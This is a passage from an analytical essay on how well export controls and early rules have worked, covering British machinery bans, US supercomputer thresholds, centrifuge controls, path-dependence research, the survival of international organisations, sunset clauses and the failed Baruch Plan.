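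Rosenbloom (2025), in *The Industrial Revolution in the United States*, calls the bans "largely ineffective". The spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine with many spindles, reached continental Europe about 4 years after its introduction in Britain. Arkwright's water frame took 10 years, and Crompton's mule, which combined the two designs, took 20. Rosenbloom takes these lags from another historian's unpublished notes. They don't show how much of the delay the law caused, because steam engines, which foreigners could simply order from Britain, also took 3 to 9 years.

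Americans were about as quick. Within five years of the jenny's patent, an immigrant weaver and a local craftsman had each built one in Philadelphia. In 1787 British customs officials stopped the American Tench Coxe from smuggling out drawings of the water frame, but he obtained models of the machines by other means within a year. By 1790, about 21 years after Arkwright's patent, the British immigrant Samuel Slater had joined two merchants in Rhode Island to set up a water-powered spinning mill. Francis Lowell, a Boston merchant, studied British textile technology during several years in Scotland and went home to plan a water-powered loom.

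A competitive industry took much longer to develop. In 1800 the United States had about 2,000 cotton spindles in operation, while Britain had 3.3 million. Even with shipping costs, British cloth was cheaper in America than American cloth, because Britain had lower labour and capital costs and much larger mills. Rosenbloom argues that learning how the machines worked was often easier than running them profitably under American conditions. The ban therefore explains little of America's slow start. It explains even less of the average adoption lag for spinning spindles, which Fink and colleagues put at 117 years from 1779. The ban on machinery was in force for only the first 64 of those years.

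Jeremy's later paper, *The Invention and Diffusion of New Technology in the Global Cotton Industry*, found that the spread of cotton technology between Britain, France and the United States depended heavily on migrant artisans. He judged that the greatest barrier was the persistent secretiveness of British cotton manufacturers, which may have delayed foreigners more than Parliament's bans did.

In 1825 the inhabitants of Nottingham petitioned Parliament to keep the export ban, arguing that exclusive possession of the machinery gave British manufacturers immense advantages (Hansard). They were right that the machinery mattered and that foreigners could use it, but Britain had no practical way to control it.

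### Computers from CoCom to Wassenaar

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee (CoCom) to keep technology from the Soviet Union and its satellites. Its members agreed on a common list of goods and could block one another's exports. McLoughlin and Fergusson see its effect in the very poor state of Soviet-bloc technology, which became clear after the bloc collapsed. This is weak evidence, because central planning could have caused much of that backwardness without an embargo.

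CoCom covered only sales to Communist countries. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their sales to everyone else as well. They later disagreed over the performance threshold, even though control should be easiest with only two suppliers. In 1993 the United States raised its threshold under the agreement to 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) without Japan's consent. Japan protested and raised its own only to 1,500. CoCom itself broke up in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to control.

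Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is much looser. Members report their sales of sensitive goods twice a year and tell each other within 60 days when they refuse a licence. But each government makes its own decisions, so one may allow the sale of a computer that another has just blocked.

In the same year the United States sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe, Japan and a few others (tier 1) needed no licence, while Iran, Iraq, North Korea and four more (tier 4) could expect a refusal. Most of the argument was about tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Several thresholds applied at once, and they are easy to confuse. The table gives the year the government announced each level.

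| American rule | Levels in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| Licence for a high-performance computer, before the tiers | 195 (1992); 1,500 (1994) |
| General licence threshold, tier 3 | 7,000 (1996); 12,300 (1999); 20,000 (February 2000); 28,000 (August 2000); 85,000 (2001); 190,000 (2002) |
| Licence for military and weapons users, tier 3 | 2,000 (1996); 6,500 (1999); same as the general threshold from August 2000 |
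| Advance notice of a sale, tier 3 | 2,000 (1997); 6,500 (1999); 12,500 (February 2000); 28,000 (August 2000) |
| Licence threshold, tier 2 | 10,000 (1996); 45,000 (August 2000); tier merged with tier 1 in 2001 |

The general threshold for tier 3 rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. Officials seem to have based it on what was on the market. They reportedly raised it to 190,000 after Intel launched its Itanium chip, because a popular server with 32 of these chips was rated at exactly that level. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, complained that officials had looked at which computers were available instead of which military uses they needed to prevent.

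### Whether anyone could still control fast computers

The 1996 rules relied heavily on *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995). It estimated that computers of up to 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control, and that those of up to 7,000 would be by 1997. Many American military applications ran at about 7,000 MTOPS, or at 10,000 and above. A useful threshold must be high enough to enforce and low enough to catch the dangerous uses. As computers improve, the lowest enforceable threshold rises but the computing power needed for those uses does not, so eventually no threshold can meet both conditions.

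GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) challenged the claim that these machines were beyond control. The Stanford team had assumed that a machine becomes untraceable about two years after its release, as owners replace it and sellers lose track of where it goes. The auditors found no evidence or analysis to support this assumption. They also found that American firms dominated the market. Two of the three Japanese competitors told them that they had made no sales to tier 3 countries. Russia, China and India had built their own machines, but apparently not very capable ones. GAO concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions.

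Neither Stanford nor the Defense Department had assessed what rival countries could do with the computers. The Energy Department assessed this in 1998, more than two years after the government had relaxed the rules. It found that how much a fast computer helps a nuclear programme depends on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on having good data from past tests. A new nuclear state could design only crude weapons, for which personal computers were adequate. Russia had so much testing experience that better computers would add relatively little. China stood to gain the most, especially if a treaty banned all tests. The first two premises were therefore both true for only a few countries.

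Clustering then undermined the third premise. Programmers link cheap computers that each stay under the limit, and split a large calculation into parts that the machines handle at the same time. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had used readily available parts to build clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the threshold of 28,000 that the president had just announced. A research centre in India, a tier 3 country, already had a cluster.

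GAO judged the controls ineffective only two years after finding that large machines were hard to get. Both findings can be right, because a country can cluster smaller machines instead. But officials at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory told the auditors that a cluster is harder to run than to build. Unless a vendor supplies the right software, staff have to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand.

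In 1998, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer reached a conclusion between GAO's two. They found controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". Fast computers had many important uses, but it was getting harder to name one that strongly satisfied all three premises.

### A statute that outlived its purpose

The US government had two ways to respond to clustering. It could measure computers differently or give up the controls.

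In December 2005 the Wassenaar members replaced the old measure with "adjusted peak performance", which counts how fast a computer adds and multiplies numbers of at least 64 bits, the kind of arithmetic common in scientific work. The United States wrote it into its own rules in 2006. It was probably a better measure of useful speed, but changing the measure doesn't stop anyone from linking uncontrolled machines. In 2001 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, had argued that no single number could adequately describe a networked system and that the US government should drop such controls.

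President Clinton also wanted to end them by January 2001, but the defence act for fiscal year 1998, which Congress passed in November 1997, limited his power to do so. It required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If any of four departments objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. Officials also had to inspect every such computer after delivery. The president could raise the notification level only by sending Congress a justification and waiting six months. If computers improved as fast as the licence thresholds rose, a new level was about a quarter too low by the time it took effect.

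In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted against repealing these provisions, by 217 votes to 207. Opponents of repeal could point to real incidents, such as a Chinese military research institute obtaining a Sun Microsystems computer without an export licence in 1997. Repeal also offered fairly little to business. In fiscal 2004, licence applications for computer equipment, technology and software going to China covered only $35 million of goods, while American computer exports worldwide were worth $24 billion. Each increase in the thresholds probably also weakened the case for repeal, because it freed the sellers with the most reason to complain.

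The law created work for officials even where it protected little. By January 2002, they had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some for computers that were no longer advanced enough to need controls.

### Gas centrifuges

A gas centrifuge can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, and supplier countries have long restricted the equipment, partly through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued that such restrictions no longer provide much protection. The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s, and industry almost everywhere has improved since then. Kemp reviewed previously secret British and American government studies and the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, and concluded that nearly any state could now build the basic machine without foreign help or controlled materials.

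In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said that technology had once been a barrier, but that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with resources that many or most developing countries could arguably gather today.

Kemp's barrier is a fixed level of performance, like the 195 MTOPS of 1992. A state that wants a bomb doesn't need the newest enrichment method if the old one works, though the most advanced methods may still be very hard. Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* describes how an American enrichment company abandoned the country's own laser-based method in 1999, after 27 years of work and more than $2 billion.

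If Kemp is right, the third premise does not hold for centrifuges. He adds that a secret centrifuge programme is extremely hard to detect. LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* concludes that governments should rely less on restricting supply and more on influencing what states want.

Several studies support a larger role for supply. Kroenig (2009) used data on sensitive nuclear transfers between states and found that countries which received such help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. If help speeds up a programme, denying it should slow the programme down. But only about ten countries have built nuclear weapons, a very small sample for a statistical study. States that want a bomb are also the most likely to seek help, so their motives may explain part of the pattern. Kroenig also found that domestic capacity had a similar effect, which fits Kemp's view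 that an industrial country can manage without imports.

Fuhrmann argues in *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* that help with civilian nuclear technology makes states more willing to start a weapons programme, because it gives them nuclear scientists and a nuclear bureaucracy. If he is right, supply and motive are even harder to separate, since exporters can create some of the demand they later try to restrain.

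*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) disputes this link. It argues that a civilian programme adds technical ability, but also makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. On this view, selling civilian technology can give suppliers some influence over the buyer.

Most countries that could build a bomb haven't done so. Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, finds that states with the technology to produce bomb material have tended to delay or forgo weapons for the past five decades. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges but did not go on to build weapons. Kemp argues that this is because most states value their economic and security ties with countries such as the United States more than a bomb, and because many regard giving up nuclear weapons as part of being a responsible country.

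This restraint fits Kemp's claim that motives now matter most, but it doesn't show that export controls are useless. Volpe counts only a handful of countries that ever acquired the technology to make bomb material, far fewer than Kemp's twenty, presumably because developing a centrifuge is easier than running a full production plant. Kemp thinks that internal political and bureaucratic weaknesses held back Libya and possibly Iraq, and that technical barriers can make such weaknesses worse. Losing a foreign supplier may still delay a badly run programme by years.

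### What denial buys

American computer controls probably delayed access to any given level of performance by a couple of years. In September 1998, Japanese and American firms were competing to sell machines of about 20,000 MTOPS and above. A civilian buyer in China then needed a licence for one, but by August 2000 no longer did. Even before the change, the American government generally approved licences for civilian buyers, so the controls often imposed only paperwork. Buyers with military connections could face closer scrutiny and perhaps a longer wait.

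Controls can also raise a rival's costs. Gladstone estimated in 1843 that foreign manufacturers had paid about 50% more than British ones for machinery when they depended on smugglers, and 20% to 30% more once Belgian firms made comparable machines. Some supporters of the export ban had calculated that machinery accounted for no more than 5% of the value of the finished goods. On these figures, the ban raised a foreign rival's total costs by at most about 2.5% at first and by 1% to 1.5% later. Gladstone was arguing for repeal and had reason to make the benefit look small, but the 5% figure came from the ban's supporters.

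Restricting a more expensive input could do more damage. If a controlled part made up half of a product's cost, the same 50% premium would add 25% to the total.

The government also learns from licence applications who is buying a machine and what for. The United States learned less this way after 1996, when it let exporters decide for themselves whether most sales needed a licence. It issued 395 computer licences in fiscal 1995 and 42 in 1997, and exporters' reports on their other sales were incomplete, according to GAO. Inspectors could confirm where a computer was but not what its owner did with it, and China allowed no inspections before 1998. Still, the United States got the Sun computer back from the Chinese institute within the year.

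### Substitution

The clearest evidence that export bans can create competitors comes from Belgium. Its machinery exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, though 1838 was a year of unusual speculation. Gladstone blamed the British ban, and cited an Italian buyer who had offered to order machinery from England if the ban were lifted, but ordered from Belgium when Gladstone couldn't promise that.

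The opposite happened after Britain relaxed its rules for some machines. Belgian makers complained that English competitors were displacing them, and Zurich reportedly stopped making cotton machinery. Zurich's manufacturers still ordered flax machinery from France and Belgium when they couldn't get it from Leeds without risk. Much of this testimony came from British machine-makers who wanted the ban lifted, but it is convincing because output moved in both directions as the rules changed.

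Cutting off finished goods can have a similar effect. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2015) compared regions of the French Empire during the Napoleonic Wars. Regions that the wars shielded more from British trade expanded mechanised cotton spinning more than regions that remained exposed, and still had more of it in the long run. The French already knew how to build the machines, so they gained a market without British competitors.

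The American evidence is less clear. Rosenbloom reports that after the United States stopped trading with Britain and France in December 1807, new mills opened and the price of cloth relative to raw cotton nearly doubled by 1814. But in *Trade disruptions and early US industrialization*, Davis and Irwin (2026) use detailed production data and doubt that the disruptions of 1807 to 1815 sped up American manufacturing as a whole. Cotton may have gained while other industries did not.

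Substitution, in which a country makes equipment it can't import, requires skilled people and money, so it is most likely in the countries that have most use for the technology. China's chipmakers, which can't buy the best foreign machines, are in roughly this position. Substitution can also deprive the exporting government of information, because a state that makes its own equipment leaves fewer orders and shipments for others to notice. For centrifuges, this loss of information may matter more than the delay that export controls cause.

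## Why rules made early may last, and how often they do

A rule can outlive the conditions that produced it. The American law on computer exports, for example, stayed in force after clusters of cheap machines had defeated much of its purpose. But the argument for early rules depends on such rules lasting fairly often and continuing to change what actors do. Social scientists use the theory of path dependence to explain why early choices might last, and they have a smaller body of evidence on how often policies and organisations survive.

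### How early chance fixes later shares

People often use "path dependence" to mean just that history matters. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, prefers a narrower meaning, in which each step in one direction makes further steps in that direction more likely because switching to an alternative becomes harder.

The standard illustration is the Pólya urn. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another ball of the same colour and repeats this many times. One possible start looks like this:

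| Draw | Red balls afterwards | Black balls afterwards | Chance that the next ball is red |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Red | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Red | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Black | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Red | 4 | 2 | 67% |

The share of red balls swings widely at first and then settles, because each new ball is a smaller part of the total. Before the first draw, every final share is equally likely. The first draw is random, but it moves the expected final share of red from one-half to either one-third or two-thirds. The thousandth draw moves it by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Red has a 75% chance of ending up with the majority if the first ball drawn is red, and a 94% chance if the first three are.

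Page (2006) points out in *Path Dependence* that even this urn's future depends only on how many reds and blacks have been drawn, not on their order. Three reds followed by a black have a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, or 1 in 20. A black followed by three reds has the same probability and leaves the urn in the same state. Order may matter for real institutions, for instance if a rule written before an industry exists shapes the industry, while the same rule written later has to fit around it.

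Page also describes an urn that works the other way, where drawing a red ball means adding a black one, and vice versa. An early red makes black more likely, and the shares always end up equal. Politics can work like this if a victory for one side mobilizes the other. In such a system, the past affects what happens next but not the final outcome, so evidence that a rule mattered for ten years is weak evidence that it will matter for a hundred.

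A theorem makes permanent influence even harder to establish. If a system has a finite number of possible states, fixed chances of moving between them, and some route from any state to any other, however unlikely, then its starting point makes no difference in the long run. For example, suppose legislators have a 0.5% chance each year of repealing a law if it is in force, and a 0.5% chance of passing it if it isn't. Passing the law today raises the chance that it will be in force in a century by 37 percentage points, but raises the chance that it will be in force in a thousand years by less than a hundredth of a point.

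A rule can therefore last as long as its makers could reasonably care about and still not be locked in. Its influence is permanent only if something prevents people from reversing it, which some people fear advanced AI could do.

### From technologies to institutions

The economists Paul David and Brian Arthur developed these ideas mainly for technologies. David's best-known example was the QWERTY keyboard, and others have used the theory to explain why VHS beat Betamax and why light-water reactors prevailed in the United States. Arthur listed four conditions under which a technology that gets ahead tends to stay ahead. Pierson follows the economic historian Douglass North in arguing that institutions often meet all four:

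- Set-up costs. A firm that has paid for a factory wants to keep using it, and governments that have negotiated a treaty and hired its inspectors would have to pay again for a new one.
- Learning. Officials and companies get better at working with a rule over time, and they would lose some of that skill if the rule changed.
- Coordination. A technical standard or a reporting form is more useful to each country when other countries use it too.
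- Expectations. People prefer to back the arrangement that they expect others to back, which helps to make the expectation come true.

David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, emphasizes expectations. People learn from shared experience what others will probably do, so they can coordinate without anyone directing them. For example, if everyone kept to the left yesterday, drivers have reason enough to do so today.

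Rules also create groups with a reason to defend them. North observed that if a society's institutions reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. Pierson adds that whoever wins power can use it to change the rules in their favour, so a small early advantage can grow.

Political systems are also designed to make change difficult, partly through veto points, which are stages at which a person or body can block a decision. If repealing a rule needs the consent of four bodies, and each independently has a 70% chance of agreeing, the chance that all four agree is only 24%. Pierson thinks politics also corrects mistakes less effectively than markets do, because politicians face less competition and have shorter time horizons.

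An early rule can have effects long after it ends. Page retells the political scientist Jacob Hacker's account of American health insurance. During the Second World War, wage controls stopped firms from raising pay but not from improving benefits, so firms that were short of workers offered health cover. Workers and unions came to expect it, and a health system developed that catered more to firms than to individuals. Employer insurance has long outlasted the wage controls. Anyone who looked only at which laws survived would miss this influence.

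### Whether lasting choices are simply good ones

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in 1995 that important path dependence is rare. As Pierson reports their argument, if nobody could have known at the time that another option was better, calling the choice inefficient is just hindsight. If somebody could have known, that person could usually have made money by backing the better option, with the help of patents and investors, and the market would have adopted it. So when a technology lasts, it is most likely because it was good enough. Critics also deny that better technologies lost in famous cases such as QWERTY.

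Pierson replies that an unavoidable mistake can still explain why one society differs from another. He also argues that the market argument hardly applies to institutions, since nobody can patent a better constitution or raise venture capital to build one. These are good reasons to think bad rules could survive for a long time, but they don't show that the rules which have survived are bad.

Both explanations can also be true at once. In another of Page's urns, drawing either colour makes that colour more likely next time, but the effect is much stronger for brown than for maroon, and brown always takes over eventually. Someone who saw only the final urn could not tell whether brown took over because of an early lucky draw or would have done so anyway.

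To tell whether rules last because they are good or because they came early, researchers need cases where luck decided which places adopted them. If merit determines what survives, places that narrowly missed out on a good rule should soon adopt it, and places that narrowly adopted a bad one should repeal it, so the difference between adopters and non-adopters should fade. If early adoption itself makes rules last, the difference should remain.

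### Claims about persistence over centuries

Many researchers have instead compared places with different histories. Well-known studies link medieval pogroms to later support for the Nazis, the slave trade to slower development in modern Africa, and colonial boundaries to poverty in Peru today. If these findings are right, early events can have effects that last for centuries.

Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, show that the statistical evidence for such claims is much weaker than it looks. Neighbouring places resemble each other, so data from a hundred towns may amount to far fewer than a hundred independent observations. Broad regional differences, such as those between northern and southern Italy, can also make two unrelated things look connected.

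Their simulation shows how serious this is. They scattered 250 imaginary towns across a map and gave each a "historical" value and a "modern" value. Each value tended to be similar in nearby towns, but the two were unrelated. They then tested for a link using a common method that ignores the resemblance between neighbours. Researchers usually take a t-statistic (an estimate divided by its standard error) above about 2 as evidence of a real effect. Chance should produce one that large about 5% of the time, but 38% of the simulations did, and 8% gave values above 4.

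Conley and Kelly then re-examined a leading result from each of 30 published studies. They removed broad geographical trends and treated large groups of neighbouring places as the units of evidence. Most of the original results had p-values of around 0.001 or lower, so chance alone would rarely produce them. After the corrections, only 2 of the 30 were significant at the usual 5% level, and 2 more at 10%. Kelly had earlier examined 25 studies in *Understanding Persistence* and found that basic checks for geographical trends typically cut the estimated effects by more than half.

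None of this disproves the effects. Conley and Kelly stress that they are not trying to refute individual studies, and that the data may be too weak to show a real effect. But these studies give little support to the claim that early rules will shape the distant future.

### Policies decided by close votes

Close referendums provide better evidence. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) gives the abstract of a study by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, who tracked more than 800 US state policies put to close referendums since 1900. A referendum counted as close if the result was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50%.

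The method is a regression discontinuity design, which here compares proposals that narrowly passed into law with ones that narrowly failed. A proposal that wins 50.5% of the vote is probably much like one that wins 49.5%, and something as minor as the weather on polling day could have reversed the results. If the two groups differ decades later, the most likely cause is the result of the vote. This also avoids most of the trouble with maps, since there is no obvious reason for luck near the 50% line to depend on geography.

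After 100 years, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. If passing a policy never makes it less likely to be in force later, the close vote determined whether about 40% of the policies were in force a century later. Another 40% or so would have been in force either way, and about 20% would not have been in force even if they had passed.

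Many of the defeated proposals passed within the first few years or decades, after which the two groups converged much more slowly. Freitas-Groff puts the half-life of the effect at about 50 years. Organisations that judge political campaigns by their cost-effectiveness have often assumed that a win brings a policy forward by about five years. Freitas-Groff thinks the average gain is probably at least 100 years, though that estimate extrapolates beyond the period the data cover.

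The pattern was similar across topics and for left-wing and right-wing policies. It didn't depend on how important a policy seemed or how much it was expected to cost. Leaving out policies that had arguably become obsolete made the effect larger, because legislators often repeal such laws. Smaller samples of acts of Congress, state legislation and referendums in other countries gave broadly similar results.

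So a policy's merit can't fully explain why it survives. The study doesn't establish whether the surviving policies are worse than the alternatives. Many may be about as good as what would have replaced them.

The results also fit path dependence less well than one might expect. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies build their own support over time, or that voters change their minds after living with a policy. A decline in salience, or public attention, fits the results best. A proposal reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then returns to normal, and hardly anyone tries to repeal the policy if it passed or to propose it again if it failed. This pattern is closer to the law with a small yearly chance of change than to the Pólya urn.

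### How far the finding applies to treaties

A rule about a fast-changing technology may not benefit from this kind of neglect. As a capacity spreads, more companies and governments have a reason to care about the rule, and some will gain from weakening it. Freitas-Groff found that policies likely to attract more interest after the vote persisted less, though the difference was not dramatic.

Policies also seem to persist less when politicians can adjust them by degrees. In Congress, a failed proposal often passed later in a weaker form, and tax policies showed some signs of a similar pattern. A yes-or-no vote on a ban leaves less room for such adjustment. Treaties and control thresholds contain many numbers that negotiators can raise or lower, so a narrow early victory may affect the final number less than it affects whether a rule exists at all.

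The data also come from close votes. A simulation by Freitas-Groff suggests that for policies with more than 55% support, the effect of passing is about a quarter smaller after 100 years, because popular proposals tend to pass eventually anyway. But that assumes somebody has already proposed the policy. If only its supporters would ever have proposed it, a successful campaign has a larger effect, about 60 percentage points by one estimate.

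The most important difference is that a state law applies to everyone in the state, including those who voted against it, while a country can leave a treaty or never join. Countries that gain the capacity later are in an especially strong position to stay out, because they didn't make the bargain and may not have needed its help.

The study also measures whether a policy or some version of it is in force, not whether it still achieves anything. A rule that depends on a technical number can become ineffective within a few years while remaining in force.

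### How often international organisations die

The record of international organisations is a closer comparison for treaties. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states and a permanent headquarters or secretariat. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist.

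The organisations that died had lasted an average of 23 years, and about half of them died within two decades of founding. This average leaves out the survivors, so it does not estimate how long a new organisation will last. Of 24 organisations founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015. The risk of dying seems highest in the early decades, as it is for referendum policies.

An early regime can last for decades, but a shift in the balance of power behind it can end even a strong one. European powers set up a commission in 1856 to regulate shipping on the lower Danube, with its own ships, police and courts. It survived the Austro-Prussian War and Germany's defeat in the First World War, but dissolved in 1939, when Russia's growing power in eastern Europe undermined Western control of the river.

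Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that international organisations died more often around the world wars and other upheavals. Those with worldwide membership survived better than regional ones, and those with several broad purposes survived better than those with a narrow one, probably because they could adapt. Technical and scientific organisations were less likely to die than others, and when they did, a similar body often replaced them. Security organisations died more often and usually had no replacement. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to control a weapon through a new body, although survival may depend less on the type of organisation than on the kind of problem governments give it.

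*The Death of Major International Organizations* finds that major international organisations dissolve at considerably lower rates than minor ones, but identifies 21 major ones that have died since 1815.

*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* gives some support to the view that a regime can survive the loss of its leader. It finds that an international organisation is more likely to die if several members leave, but that one withdrawal may make no difference. When the dominant power in a region leaves, the organisation sometimes reforms and becomes stronger.

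### Alive on paper

An organisation can die while its work continues. Of the 218 organisations that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted as having died, 61 were replaced by a successor and 40 merged with or were absorbed by another. For instance, the League of Nations handed several functions to the United Nations, and the UN's refugee agency continued much of the work of the International Refugee Organization. But 110 organisations, about a fifth of all those founded, simply dissolved, expired or faded away.

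Organisations can also survive without achieving much. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) covers 70 economic organisations that aimed at free trade between their members, using data from 1948 to 2013. About 52% were alive, 10% were dead and 38% were "zombies", which still held meetings but made little progress towards their goals. The share of dead organisations is much lower than in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's study, partly because Gray covers only one type of organisation and classifies each one year by year.

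Gray counted an organisation as dead in any year when a standard yearbook left it out or listed it as inactive. To distinguish living organisations from "zombies", she used a gravity model, which predicts how much two countries will trade from the size of their economies, the distance between them and features such as a shared language. An organisation was a zombie if its members still met but traded less than predicted.

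This measure of functional persistence is useful but crude. The model predicts how much countries would trade without an agreement, so an organisation can count as alive when its members trade only as much as they would have anyway. An organisation can also count as a zombie while doing valuable work in another field. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little for trade, but it moved into security and built what many people regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system.

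Gray attributes the differences mostly to staff. Organisations did better when their officials could make decisions independently and when their headquarters were in cities where skilled people wanted to live. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, partly to honour the prime minister who had helped found it. Guyana was fairly prosperous by regional standards at the time, but it later became one of the poorest countries in the hemisphere. The secretariat stayed in Georgetown even though the founders' reasons for choosing it soon stopped mattering, and it struggled to fill senior posts.

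A zombie organization may also recover. The Arab Maghreb Union stopped holding full meetings in 1994 and resumed them in 2012, after the Arab Spring. Gray (2026) argues in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* that stagnation is not always failure, because continued meetings preserve legal authority and institutional memory that members can use when politics changes. An organization that persists formally but no longer functions can therefore still be useful, because governments can revive it instead of negotiating a new one.

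### Sunset and review clauses

Early rule-makers who worry about Collingridge's dilemma can set a date in the rule for reconsidering it. A sunset clause ends the rule on a set date unless somebody renews it. A review clause requires the rule-makers to re-examine the rule by a set date, but the rule stays in force if they do nothing.

A sunset clause makes a rule less likely to last, because any body that could have blocked its repeal can instead block its renewal. Suppose again that a decision needs the consent of four independent bodies, and that each has a 70% chance of favouring the rule. An ordinary rule would survive more than 99% of the time, because repeal requires all four to turn against it. With the same support, a rule with a sunset clause would survive only 24% of the time, because all four have to support renewal. The actual difference is probably smaller, since real decisions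 are rarely independent and negotiators can strike deals, but whether a rule continues or expires by default may still matter more than winning over one more supporter.

Both clauses also force people to pay attention to the rule. If Freitas-Groff is right that policies last because people forget about them, a fixed date for reconsideration addresses the cause directly. A review clause puts the rule at less risk but also has less effect, since officials can hold the review and change nothing.

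The history of international organisations offers only a little evidence on how sunset clauses work. Just 4 of the 218 deaths of organisations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data happened because a founding treaty expired. One of the four was the European Coal and Steel Community, which ended in 2002, long after the European Union had become the main body for cooperation between its members. Most organisations have no fixed term, which would keep the number low. Governments may also usually renew treaties that are about to expire, which would make sunset clauses a weak threat. The count of deaths can't show how often governments do this, because it leaves out organisations that had a fixed term and renewed it.

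For a technology that is improving quickly, a sunset clause is probably best applied to numerical thresholds. A treaty could make the duty to report large sales permanent but let the threshold lapse every two years, so that officials have to choose a new one. If they can't agree, the duty applies to nothing, and any member who wants that outcome can get it by refusing to agree. The drafters could avoid this by keeping the old threshold in force until members agree on a new one, but the clause would then work like a review clause, and an obsolete threshold could stay in force.

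## Nuclear rules after the end of the American monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country that could make atomic bombs. The American government proposed a nuclear treaty during this period, but the talks failed. The main international nuclear rules date from 1957 and later, when at least three countries had the bomb. That is later than we would expect if rules were easiest to make while few actors hold a capacity.

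### The Baruch Plan

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 argued that inspection alone could never be enough to stop countries from making bombs. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help to make a bomb. Countries could still run ordinary power stations on fuel from the authority. The United States would hand over its bombs and plants in stages. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would hold them all if the system collapsed.

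Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had made the American delegate to the UN's atomic energy commission, presented a tougher version in June. His plan, as described in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), left mining and refining to private companies and demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack. No country could use its Security Council veto to block a punishment. The plan would start with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States could keep making bombs through most of the process.

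Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. Countries would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

Much of the dispute was about which side had to act first. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, observed that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, which were that the Americans didn't know how far its research had got or how much uranium it had. Baruch's survey would have made the Soviet Union reveal both before the United States gave up anything, and the United States could then have withdrawn. Gromyko's proposal would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check whether other countries were building bombs.

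The Soviet government had other objections. Inspectors who found its plants could help an attacker bomb them, and Stalin opposed letting any foreign missions into the country. A Soviet physicist who advised the delegation expected any controlling body to be American in practice, because the United States and its allies dominated the UN.

In December 1946, ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. According to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, negotiations continued until the first Soviet test in 1949, and the UN commission closed in 1952.

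### Why the monopoly did not bring agreement

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each probably have been enough. Some, such as the quarrels over Poland and Iran, had little to do with how many countries held the bomb, while others came from the monopoly itself.

When only one side has a weapon, the two sides can't make matching concessions. Any sequence of steps leaves one of them exposed for a while, and in 1946 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union trusted the other enough to accept that. Zaidi and Dafoe include military parity among the few changes that might have made a deal possible, because equally armed sides can more easily make matching concessions.

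The monopoly also made American officials overconfident. In 1944 the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought it would take much longer. He believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium, and he compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to a car. Officials who agreed with him saw little reason to give up a weapon they expected to monopolize for many years, and some hoped it would win them concessions elsewhere. The first Soviet test came four years after the first American one, so Bush and Conant were close to right.

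Stalin had good reason to end the American monopoly before agreeing to rules that might preserve it. After Hiroshima, he committed fully to building a Soviet bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb.

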